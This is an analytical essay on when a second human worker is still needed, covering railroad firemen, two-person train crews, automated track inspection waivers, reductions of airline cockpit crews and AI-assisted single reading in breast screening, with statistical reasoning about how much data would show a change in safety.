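While the award ran, the railroads cut about 18,000 firemen, paid some $36 million in separation benefits and found comparable jobs for 1,200 people, according to *Bhd. of R.R. Trainmen v. The Akron & Barberton Belt R.R. Co.* (1968), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington. The benefits averaged $2,000 per job cut. The railroads later said they had saved more than $1 billion in six years, so the benefits came to less than 4% of the savings. Delay was a greater burden than the payments, because the railroads had to keep thousands of long-serving firemen until they left of their own accord, a process called attrition.

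Contemporary sources disagree about how many firemen there were. Holtzoff wrote that the dispute involved about 30,000 employees, while Time reported 33,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) gave 40,000 and predicted that the railroads would dismiss only 3,500 of them outright. About 20,000 firemen remained in 1970, including those on passenger trains. Adding the 18,000 lost jobs gives 38,000, so the Crimson's figure probably included passenger firemen too. Its 3,500 was a forecast of dismissals, whereas the 18,000 seems to include people who accepted severance pay or were no longer working regularly.

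Emergency Board No. 164's *PEB 164 Report* gives a lower total of about 27,800 people represented by the union on the major railroads, including some engineers and the "hostlers" who moved locomotives around terminals. The dispute the board heard began only in December 1963, so the count may date from after the cuts had started.

### Dead-man controls and state laws

Without a fireman, a freight engineer usually still had a brakeman with him, but a yard engineer could be left alone, with nobody to stop the locomotive if he collapsed. The award therefore let a yard engine run without a fireman only if it had a working dead-man control, a device that applies the brakes when the engineer lets go of it.

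This condition delayed some removals by years. Galveston Wharves, which ran a single yard with five regular crews, ordered the controls early in 1965. After late deliveries and faulty equipment, it finished installing them in December 1966, nine months after the award had expired. The following month it announced that it would eliminate four firemen's jobs. The union sued and lost in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (D.C. Cir. 1969). The control could stop a locomotive if the engineer fainted, but it did not replace the fireman's other yard duties, such as watching for people on the track.

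The award also had no effect on jobs that state law required. Several states had full-crew laws, which set a minimum crew for certain trains and were forerunners of today's two-person crew rule. Arkansas passed its laws in 1907 and 1913 and, according to Justia, re-examined them several times and kept them for safety. The railroads said the laws only helped keep unneeded workers employed, a practice known as featherbedding, and the evidence conflicted. The laws applied only to railroads above a certain mileage, which in practice exempted those operating solely within Arkansas. Shorter lines may carry less risk, but the exemption also spared local companies the cost.

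A state law could keep protecting firemen's jobs even after its repeal. If the state repealed the law after the award had expired, the railroad could not use the award to remove the firemen the law had protected and had to bargain for the change instead.

### After the award expired

The award expired for the firemen on 30 March 1966. Their union believed the 1950 agreement would then come back into force, and in November 1965 it had demanded most of the lost jobs back. The D.C. Circuit ruled in May 1967 that the award had created a "new plateau" of work rules, which would stay in place until the parties negotiated different ones. It also held that the railroads had broken the law by refusing to bargain over the union's proposals for future rules.

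The ruling reversed the effect of the Railway Labor Act. Before 1963, the Act's protection of existing rules had kept firemen on the trains. Now it kept most of them off, and the union, not the railroads, needed a strike to change the rules. Two years under a temporary award had changed the starting point for all later negotiations.

In 1969 the firemen's union merged with three other railroad unions, including the brakemen's, to form the United Transportation Union. The railroads and the new union then came close to agreeing on a single job that combined the fireman's and brakeman's duties, which Emergency Board No. 177 credited to the merger. Phasing out the fireman's job through attrition could protect every existing fireman but still destroy a union that represented almost nobody else, while a union that also represented brakemen could survive.

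Talks broke down over portable radios. On 7 July 1970 the union struck three railroads, the rest threatened a lockout, and President Nixon appointed the board. The union presented charts and expert testimony linking a rise in accident rates since the award to the reduction in firemen. The railroads replied that the changes in accident rates had little or no connection with firemen. The neutral members of every earlier board had held that freight and yard diesels needed firemen only under rare conditions, and the 1970 board decided that the new evidence was not compelling enough to overturn that view.

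Its report gives no accident rates, so readers can't tell how large the rise was or how well the union had ruled out other causes. Neither this evidence nor the railroads' rebuttal shows whether the cuts caused accidents. A better test would have compared similar trains in states with and without full-crew laws. Comparing crews that kept their fireman with crews that lost theirs would have been less reliable, because the union had chosen which crews kept one partly by how risky their work was.

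In 1972 the parties gave the fireman's post another purpose by making it part of a formal training programme for engineers. Engineers had traditionally started as firemen, and the union had told the 1970 board that the cuts were causing a shortage of engineers. Railroads now had to employ enough firemen to supply trainees, passenger crews and hostlers, but no particular freight or yard train had to carry one.

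In June 1985, the railroads and the union agreed to send the job's future to arbitration if talks failed, but the firemen's committees rejected the deal by 46 votes to 43. In September, Emergency Board No. 208 recommended that the railroads eliminate the job through attrition and said the firemen's duties had disappeared by 1960. About 5,000 jobs remained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The union's president, Fred Hardin, still maintained that diesels needed firemen to make running repairs, keep watch and assist the engineer. Conrail, a large freight railroad, had already agreed separately to attrition in June.

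### Featherbedding or an undervalued lookout?

The argument that the job was featherbedding is strongest for freight trains, where a brakeman was usually already in the cab and the fireman was a third lookout. The neutral members of successive panels, under presidents of both parties, found no general need for him. Canadian railroads had agreed to do without him, and the American union had itself suggested that some jobs could be cut.

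The argument for keeping firemen as lookouts is that the railroads never disputed most of that work. They kept firemen on passenger trains, where the engineer would otherwise have been alone, so they evidently thought a second person in the cab was worth paying for. They also had a financial reason to undervalue a third person, because crews, passengers and people living beside the track would bear part of the harm from an accident.

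These arguments are compatible, because a fireman could do useful work that was not worth a full wage. In 1970 the railroads put the cost of the remaining 20,000 firemen at $179 million a year, or about $9,000 each. At that rate, keeping the 18,000 jobs that were lost would have cost about $160 million a year. That would have been worthwhile only if the firemen prevented at least that much harm beyond what the brakeman and the dead-man control already prevented, or if their value as future engineers made up the difference. The railroads' estimate for restoring the jobs was higher, at $233 million. That is almost 50% more per job than existing firemen cost, and the railroads' figures for those firemen don't explain the difference.

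### Which degree of path dependence?

The 1937 agreement is hard to call a mistake. With 218 diesels in service, railroads secured labour peace by paying for a few hundred jobs. This was first-degree path dependence if they foresaw how far diesels would spread and accepted the later cost, and second-degree if they did not. The union's president clearly foresaw the spread, and according to Emergency Board No. 70, so did many others in the industry. Emergency Board No. 154 could not say what, if anything, the railroads had received in return.

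By 1959 at the latest, the freight jobs look like a third-degree case. The brakeman could take over the lookout, and an early group of diesels had already run without firemen, so a better arrangement was known. It was also feasible to phase in, since no working fireman would have lost his job if railroads had simply stopped hiring new ones then. Instead they kept hiring under the old rule, and the men with two years' service or less whom the award dismissed had joined after the railroads formally asked to abolish the post. The union's power to strike explains the delay but doesn't justify it.

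The conclusion is less certain for yard engines, where the engineer could be left alone in the cab. Nobody had measured how many accidents firemen prevented that a dead-man control could not have.

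## Why has the two-person train crew held while human track inspection is being cut?

The fireman's job was one of several that disappeared from freight trains. Crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The engineer drives, while the conductor is in charge of the train, keeps track of its cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. The largest railroads still put at least two people on every main-line train, and a 2024 Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) rule made that the default. Yet in 2025 the FRA allowed railroads to halve how often a person inspects their busier track.

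### Lac-Mégantic and the missing data

In July 2013 an engineer working alone parked an oil train for the night near Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. It rolled away and derailed in the town, where explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to evacuate. Canadian investigators could not conclude that having only one crew member had contributed to the accident. FRA later blamed the engineer's failure to follow the rules. A second crew member might have caught that mistake, but might also have gone along with it.

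FRA asked an advisory committee of railroads, unions and other interested parties to study crew size, but its working group could not agree on recommendations. In March 2016 the agency proposed a two-person minimum anyway, while admitting that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. In 2019 it withdrew the proposal because the data were still missing, and tried to override state minimum-crew laws. Two years later another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, struck down the withdrawal. It held that FRA had in effect authorised one-person crews nationwide without answering the safety concerns that most commenters had raised, so the lack of data now counted against allowing one-person crews as well.

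FRA proposed a two-person crew rule again in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour. The final rule took effect in June 2024.

### "As safe or safer"

The rule requires two people on most trains but gives railroads two ways to run with one. Small and regional railroads can do so by notifying FRA if they had already run a one-person operation for at least two years, or if a new one will carry no hazardous materials. They must also adopt certain safety procedures and fit an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes if the engineer stops responding.

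The largest railroads need FRA's approval to run trains with one person, as does any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials that way. The applicant submits a risk assessment, the public has 60 days to comment, and FRA normally decides within 120 days. It approves the plan only if one-person operation would be "as safe or safer" than two-person operation. Aviation also uses a test of equivalence.

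FRA first proposed a looser standard, "consistent with railroad safety", and said it changed the wording to give a clearer baseline. Suppose two-person trains had ten accidents per 100 million miles and one-person trains had eleven. A regulator could call the one-person rate consistent with safety, but that rate would fail the stricter test. An application that couldn't show whether the one-person rate was nine or eleven would also fail.

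The exemption for existing operations depends on a railroad's starting date. A small railroad that began hauling hazardous materials with one person in May 2022 can continue after giving notice, while one that began the same work in July 2022 has to justify it. FRA reasoned that two years of accident records give it a basis for judging an operation. The court accepted that an agency has to set such a cutoff somewhere.

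### What the judges made of the gaps

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and on 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit rejected their petitions 2–1. The majority held that an agency may rely on research, informed predictions and public comments when statistics are lacking. FRA had pointed to freight trains nearly three miles long, a rise of more than 40% between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human factors, and research on how much attention a crew's work demands. Positive train control, which automatically prevents many collisions and speeding derailments, still had outages and did not perform eight of the conductor's safety functions. A retired engineer described a small child on the track who didn't react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the child, and the engineer believed this had saved the child's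 life.

Judge Branch replied in dissent that FRA had relied largely on evidence it had found inadequate in 2019. None of the research linked crew size to accidents, and the agency's source on longer trains used data that ended in 2017. Her criticism of the accident figures is convincing because most trains already had at least two people aboard, so a rise in human error among them can't show that the second person prevents it.

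The majority has the better argument about how long proof would take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two-person trains have one serious accident every 10 million miles and that removing the conductor raises the rate by half. If small railroads run one-person trains 10 million miles a year, they should have about 15 serious accidents in a decade instead of 10. But even if the conductor made no difference, chance would produce 15 or more about one time in twelve, so FRA might not know after ten years whether removing the conductor had raised the accident rate.

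The judges also disagreed about labour costs. FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for alerters, applications and reports. If a conductor costs $100,000 a year, that sum would pay fewer than seven of them for a decade. FRA left out the wages that railroads might save by running trains with one person, reasoning that they could apply for permission to do so. The majority considered those savings speculative and noted that wages for second crew members had made up only about $2 million of the 2016 proposal's estimated cost, which ran as high as $27.7 million. Branch answered that railroads must keep paying two people while they wait for approval or if FRA refuses it. She added that the agency had told the court it expected two people to remain the general rule.

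FRA didn't put a money value on the benefits either, because it lacked the data. Its analysis therefore omits both the harm conductors prevent and the wages railroads might save, and we can't use it to tell whether the conductor is a working checkpoint or a role left over from the past.

### What a measuring machine finds

Track inspectors walk the line or ride slowly along it in a vehicle. Federal rules require them to inspect most busy main track twice a week. A track geometry system does part of this work with optical and inertial sensors mounted on a rail vehicle. It measures the distance between the rails (the gage), how straight they run, whether one is higher than the other, and how level they are along their length. An autonomous version can ride on an ordinary freight train, so it covers long distances without closing the line.

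The machine does not directly detect poor drainage, overgrown vegetation, decayed crossties, faulty rail joints or problems with switches. FRA told Congress in *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) that no combination of available technologies could find every defect its rules cover. The railroads' trade association, the Association of American Railroads (AAR), also concedes in a fact sheet for its waiver request (2025) that people are best at checking vegetation, turnouts and frogs (the castings where one rail crosses another).

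The same fact sheet cites a test in which the machine found 200 times as many defects as visual inspection. The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, argues that machines can detect only 26% of track-related defects, as reported in the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). Both figures could be right if the machine finds far more of the faults it can measure and none of the others, but neither measures how dangerous the faults are.

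### The test programmes

Between 2018 and 2022, six large railroads tested frequent machine inspections alongside different numbers of visual inspections. MxV Rail, the AAR's research arm, found that defects on the test routes fell 92%, from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles, according to the Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety*. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports that BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, cut its rate of geometry defects by 63% on its main route between Los Angeles and Chicago. Its inspectors could then concentrate on switches, crossings and rail joints. FRA (2021) reported that track geometry had caused no derailments on the test routes up to that point.

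These results are good evidence for using the machines but weaker evidence for sending out fewer inspectors, because the machines measure geometry defects, and railroads that measure more often can repair those defects sooner. CSX never went below two visual inspections a week, and FRA warned that other railroads might not have made all the cuts their programmes allowed. Railroads could already use the machines as much as they liked without permission, so the useful comparison is between machine-inspected track that also gets full visual inspection and machine-inspected track that gets less.

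Accident investigators have supported both human and automated track inspection. In September 2021 an Amtrak train derailed on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed worn rail, unstable ground, vertical movement and misalignment. NTSB's *Track Issues Led to Fatal Montana Train Derailment* (2023) warns that there is "no substitute for robust track inspection practices". But the board also renewed its call for autonomous sensors on locomotives, according to The Independent's *Montana train derailment report renews calls for automated systems*. The article adds that it was unclear whether a sensor would have caught that combination of flaws. The board made these remarks two years before the national waiver, so they do not assess it.

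### From refusal to a national waiver

FRA let BNSF reduce visual inspections on two routes in January 2021 but later refused to add more routes. In 2023 it said BNSF had not shown that a wider waiver "would improve railroad safety". A third appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (Smith, 2024) that this was the wrong test. The law allows a waiver that is in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety", so BNSF did not have to prove an improvement. The court ordered FRA to expand the waiver. Judge Graves agreed that the refusal was unlawful, but objected that the court was disregarding the agency's expertise by dictating the result.

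In October 2024, FRA's *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) proposed requiring machine runs in addition to the existing visual inspections. It called the machines "not a substitute" for inspectors. In April 2025 the AAR asked FRA to let machine runs substitute for visual inspections, and on 5 December FRA (2025) granted part of the request to any railroad that accepted its conditions.

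| | Existing rule | Railroads' request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a week | Two a month | One a week |
| Machine runs | None required on most freight track | One a month | At least one a month |
| Deadline for dealing with the worst geometry defects | No special deadline for machine findings | 48 hours | Immediately on notification |
| Deadline for other geometry defects | No special deadline for machine findings | 72 hours | 24 hours |
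| If defects exceed the limit | Does not apply | Return to the old frequency after two months over the limit | Return from the next inspection week |

The railroads wanted to cut visual inspections from 104 a year to 24, and FRA allowed a cut to 52. Unions and elected officials had objected to the reduced frequency and the slow deadlines, and the agency tightened both.

### A removal that can reverse itself

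Under the waiver, a geometry defect is a fault serious enough that trains must slow down by at least one speed class to comply with the rules. A railroad must return to the old visual inspection schedule if it has more than 2.0 of these defects per 100 miles tested, or more than 0.1 per 100 miles that require a drop of two or more classes. It stays on that schedule until the rate comes back down. Because the railroad accepted these limits in advance, FRA does not have to argue the safety case each time.

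The first of the trigger's two weaknesses is that railroads choose how to group their lines, and FRA applies the limit to each group's average. Suppose a group has five 100-mile lines, four with one defect each and one with five. The average is 1.8 defects per 100 miles, which is below the limit, so even the line with five defects keeps its reduced inspections. FRA tells railroads to group similar lines and lets them change the groups only once a year.

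More seriously, the trigger depends only on what the machine measures. Decaying crossties or a blocked drain would not set it off until they had moved the rails. FRA has separate safeguards for such cases. Railroads must report any derailment on waiver track within 24 hours, and the agency can then pause the waiver. It can also pause the waiver before any accident if its own inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railroad's, but that depends on FRA sending inspectors to the right stretch of track. Either way, returning to the old schedule also requires enough trained inspectors.

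The waiver also creates a new human checkpoint by requiring a reviewer trained and qualified by the railroad to check all the machine's data. Every fault the machine reports counts as a defect unless the reviewer decides it is an error, such as a false gage reading at a frog. The 24-hour deadline starts only after the reviewer validates the data, so a slow review delays the response.

The reviewer works for the railroad, and each dismissed fault lowers the rate that determines whether the railroad can keep its reduced inspections. Staff must verify confirmed defects on the ground, but the waiver does not require anyone to recheck the dismissed faults. The best check on the reviewer is FRA's own measuring cars, which the agency can run over the same track to compare results.

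### The waiver in use

Union Pacific and BNSF began using the waiver in the spring of 2026, CSX in July and Norfolk Southern in August, according to *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, an article from the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology.

Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August. Trains derailed just west of the city on 11 August and again on 23 October. But the railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machine only as a supplement. If so, fewer inspections can't have caused these derailments, but the line's safety record can't show that fewer inspections are safe either. FRA will not accept data for that purpose from a railroad that hasn't reduced its inspections. Each monthly report must state how much visual inspections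 have actually fallen.

### Why the outcomes differ

The two cases differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. The order of events can still rule out some of these differences as complete explanations.

The **burden of proof** explains much of the difference. Nobody has good data on what happens when the conductor is removed or human inspections are halved, so the side that has to prove its case tends to lose. A large railroad must show that one-person operation is at least as safe, whereas BNSF only had to show that fewer inspections were consistent with safety. But the crew rule dates from 2024, and large railroads had kept two-person crews since the 1990s without a federal minimum. Labour agreements and state laws more likely explain those decades, since the Railway Labor Act preserved conductors' work rules during bargaining, as it had the firemen's.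 FRA also chose the stricter wording for crews itself, so the burden of proof partly reflects whatever made the agency want to keep two-person crews.

**Measurable output** made the track waiver easier to design. FRA could set a limit of 2.0 defects per 100 miles as a condition, but no similar figure exists for the accidents a conductor prevents. Measurable output was not enough to win the waiver, since FRA already had most of the test data when it turned BNSF down in 2022 and 2023.

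A memorable disaster, Lac-Mégantic, put crew size on the agenda. FRA opened its review a month later, although the evidence that a second person would have prevented the accident was weak. The agency still abandoned its crew-size proposal six years after the disaster. People also died at Joplin because of poor track, and FRA still reduced inspections.

**Union strength** is harder to judge because unions fought for both jobs. The train crews' union represents employees at all the largest railroads and says it is the biggest railroad union in North America. The crew rule drew about 400 times as many comments as the track waiver, which received 34. That suggests a much larger campaign, though FRA gave the public 146 days to comment on the crew rule and only 60 on the waiver.

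**Political support** fits the timing of FRA's decisions better than any other explanation.

| President | Crew size | Track inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | FRA proposes a two-person rule (2016) | |
| Trump, first term | FRA withdraws it (2019) | FRA approves tests with fewer visual inspections (from 2018) |
| Biden | FRA issues the rule (2024) | FRA refuses wider waivers (2022 and 2023) and proposes adding machines without cutting inspections (2024) |
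| Trump, second term | The rule survives in court (2026) | FRA grants the national waiver (2025) |

FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks* also attributes the earlier delays to Biden's FRA administrator, Amit Bose. But the crew rule was still in force more than a year and a half into Trump's second term. This may be partly because repealing a rule is harder than granting a waiver. FRA approved the track waiver by letter in just over seven months, while repealing the crew rule would require a new proposal, public comments and reasons that could survive another lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit had already rejected one attempt to abandon crew regulation.

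**Partial removal** also made the track decision easier. An inspector who comes once a week can still find a rotten crosstie, though perhaps a few days later. Removing the conductor leaves the engineer with nobody else on board to set a hand brake or notice a mistake. FRA could still try one-person crews on a single line, because its approval process considers each operation separately. But a railroad must prove its case before such a trial begins, whereas the track waiver lets it collect the evidence as it goes.

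## How do regulators decide whether a second person is still needed in cockpits and breast screening?

Railroad regulators had almost no data on what a conductor prevents. In 1981, aviation regulators used a large accident record to settle a similar dispute, and let airlines drop the third person from the cockpit. Manufacturers now want to leave one pilot alone for part of a flight, and regulators can't judge from that record whether this would be safe. Breast-screening programmes also use two people for one task, but researchers could test removing the second person in a randomised trial.

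### The flight engineer

On early long-distance airliners, the flight engineer controlled engine power, monitored fuel consumption and repaired the aircraft at remote airfields. From 1948, a federal rule required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. Airlines objected that none of these duties remained on domestic routes. The aircraft's weight, like the locomotive weight in the firemen's 1937 agreement, was easy to check but was a poor measure of the crew's workload.

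In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload assessment and certified the Douglas DC-9 jet for two pilots. Douglas had put every flight control within both pilots' reach and every indicator within their view, and had simplified the aircraft's systems. On a later version, the DC-9-80, either of two computers could run the whole flight guidance system. Boeing designed its 757 and 767 to operate and monitor their own systems, and argued that the aircraft would do this more reliably than a third crew member.

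The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but United Airlines flew it with three crew members until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. In 1970, a federal arbitration panel required United to carry the third crew member for the length of one union contract, and three other airlines followed. Pilots at one of them, Wien, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the third position.

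By then the argument for the post had changed, as it had for the locomotive fireman. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, said a third person helped the pilots at busy moments, took over if one collapsed, and watched for other aircraft.

### The 1981 task force

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80 for two pilots, and ALPA objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that an agreement to set up a presidential task force averted a pilots' walkout in March 1981. President Reagan appointed a NASA official, an Air Force general and John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, to the task force.

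*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) examined 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a crew member as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
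| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which had a crew of three. The last row favours three-person crews, but their aircraft tended to fly longer routes, so counting hours instead of departures improves their record. McLucas and colleagues preferred departures because most accidents happen near airports, but neither measure compares the same aircraft on the same routes.

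The union had better support from reports of near misses. In a confidential reporting system, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews reported a near collision that they had seen in time to avoid, the third member had spotted the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, slightly more than an equal one-third share, despite having a poorer view than the other two. The task force gave these reports little weight because they were voluntary and unverified, and because it often had to infer the crew's size.

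The task force found 59 cases of crew incapacitation over the decade, 49 of them on aircraft with three-person crews, which have more people who can fall ill. None of the cases it knew of had led to a fatal accident on a US airline. It also reviewed the FAA's workload tests, in which pilots flew the DC-9-80 on simulated airline schedules for three days at a time and rated the work. ALPA wanted two- and three-person crews compared in a full simulation. The task force replied that training, personality and procedures would hide any effect of crew size in a practical experiment.

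McLucas and colleagues concluded that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety" on the DC-9-80, 757, 767 or Airbus A310. After more than 19 million departures with two-person crews, the safety records of two-person and three-person crews were statistically indistinguishable, and they inferred that two-person crews were "at least as safe". That inference goes too far, because a study can miss a real difference when it has too few accidents. It is more convincing for ordinary crew errors than for mid-air collisions, which a third pair of eyes was supposed to prevent. Excluding collisions the crew couldn't have avoided, two-person crews had three and three-person crews had five. These counts are consistent with a collision rate for two-person crews anywhere from about a quarter to about four times the rate for three-person crews.

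United stopped flying the 737 with three-person crews that year. Eastern Air Lines, the 757's first customer, had agreed under union pressure to keep a three-person cockpit crew, but the 757 entered service with two pilots. Two pilots became the normal minimum for large airliners, with relief pilots on long flights.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

Manufacturers have since proposed two further reductions. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept, and both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole route alone. Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for extended minimum-crew operations between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. Long flights that now carry three or four pilots could eventually carry two (Aviacionaldia, *European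 regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030*, 2023).

European rules require two pilots on every commercial turbojet. *Single-pilot airline operations* notes that Britain's two-pilot minimum for public transport aircraft above 5,700 kilograms has extra protection because it is set in legislation as well as in a regulator's rules.

EASA commissioned a study of whether the sleeping-pilot arrangement could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. This is a comparative test, like the "as safe or safer" rule for one-person trains. The FAA's test in 1980 was easier to pass. Douglas had to show that two pilots were sufficient for safe operation, and the FAA believed it had no power to make the company test a crew of three as well.

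Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined events that can happen in cruise, from a fuel leak to a hijacking, and asked who would notice each one and who would act. They used a survey of pilots and two sets of simulator experiments in which one pilot was away from the controls for up to 150 minutes.

Pilot incapacitation was the hardest problem. In an older simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had become subtly unwell. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every kind of impairment as reliably as a second pilot. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but might not notice that the pilot was confused, and cargo flights may have no attendants.

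**Fatigue** undermined part of the case for the change, which Airbus had presented as a way to give pilots better rest. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. A woken pilot may be little help at first, because grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery badly. In one experiment, most pilots found it hard to follow a rule that kept the woken colleague out of decisions for a fixed time.

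In a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone, with no one to cross-check the decision, chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned. One case doesn't establish how often such errors happen, but it illustrates the kind of error a second pilot is there to catch.

Workload was comfortable in normal flight but could become high during a complicated system failure, though this varied widely between crews. Pilots who called their colleague back early in a medical emergency had an easier time than those who waited, so safety would depend partly on a lone pilot recognising trouble before it became urgent. The pilot at the controls also could not leave the seat to use the toilet, which healthy pilots do about every two hours on average.

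Some results were better for the manufacturers. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been asleep, but few crews took part, and the fire started after the second pilot had returned to the cockpit. Airlines can already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, so flying briefly with one alert pilot is not new. The proposal would make that period about three times as long and move the resting pilot out of the cockpit.

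Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is weaker than finding that one-pilot cruise is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so nobody could assess how well those systems would work. The finding went against the manufacturers because they had to prove equivalence.

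EASA accepted the result. It will first promote new cockpit technology, such as alertness monitors, in aircraft that still have two pilots, and will consider smaller crews only if that technology proves beneficial there. The agency had originally planned to decide on smaller crews in 2027, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. EASA is also moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, including cockpit systems, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

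Pilots' groups expect the proposal to return. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) warns that the pressure for one-pilot flying "has not ended". A working paper for the 2025 assembly of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, argues that any change to the two-pilot standard must improve safety rather than just maintain it, and that there is no proof the sleeping-pilot concept would do so.

In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, which are small business jets. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with its rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). If many operators ignored the exemption's conditions, the jets' safety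 record is a poor guide to how safe single-pilot flights would be when operators follow those conditions. By October, the FAA's head supported looking for another way to allow these flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

### The second radiologist

Many European breast-screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammogram and settle any disagreement before deciding whether to call her back. The second reader is there to find cancers that the first missed.

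A Swedish trial tested whether most women still needed that second reader once AI had examined the images. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. Interim results showed 44% fewer readings than with double reading. For comparison, if two people read ten of every hundred mammograms and one person reads the rest, the total falls from 200 readings to 110, or by 45%.

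Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under double reading, without raising more false alarms. These percentages count a cancer as missed if a doctor diagnosed it before the woman's next screening. These interval cancers were the trial's main measure because they include the tumours that screening should have caught.

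The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, with 82 cases against 93 in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. But the researchers set out to show that the new method was no more than 20% worse, and even an 18% increase would meet that condition. The 1981 task force did not say how large an increase in risk it needed to rule out.

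The trial added AI and removed most of the second readings at the same time. It shows that the new combination can replace the old one, but not that the second reader had become useless. A third group with both AI and two readers might have done better still. The railroads' track tests had the same limitation, since the machines' benefits could hide a loss from fewer human inspections.

At least one screening programme, in Denmark's Capital Region, had changed its practice before these results. It introduced AI in late 2021 and began to have only one radiologist read the mammograms that the software scored as low-risk. Lauritzen and colleagues reported in *Radiology* in 2024 that reading work fell by about a third and the detection rate rose. Their study compared different women before and after the change, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

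### How many flights would it take?

Suppose a regulator knows how often something goes wrong under the old arrangement and wants to test whether a change has doubled that rate. It needs enough cases to expect about ten events at the old rate, or about 20 if the rate has doubled. If it treats 16 or more events as evidence of harm, it will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time when the rate hasn't changed, and detect a real doubling about 84% of the time.

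| Event | Rate under the old arrangement | Cases needed to expect ten |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancer after double reading | 1.76 per 1,000 women | About 5,700 women |
| Crew-related accident with a crew of three | 1.73 per million flights | About 5.8 million flights |
| Avoidable mid-air collision with a crew of three | 0.2 per million flights | About 50 million flights |

The first two rates are nearly the same number, but the aviation rate is per million and the other is per thousand, so the aviation study has to be about a thousand times larger. The Swedish trial had about 53,000 women in each group because it was designed to detect a change much smaller than a doubling.

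By 1981, two-person crews had made enough flights to reveal a doubling of crew-related accidents, but far too few to reveal a doubling of mid-air collisions. A test that needed 50 million flights would take 137 years at 1,000 flights a day. If the old accident rate were also uncertain and the regulator had to compare two equal groups, each group would need about 90 million flights. A trial of one-pilot cruise could take even longer, because accidents are rarer in cruise than near airports.

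Regulators divide a rare accident into steps that are easier to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone pilot collapses on one flight in 500,000 and that an alarm misses one collapse in 200. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected collapse in 100 million flights. Medical records could supply the rate of collapse, and a few thousand simulator runs could test the alarm.

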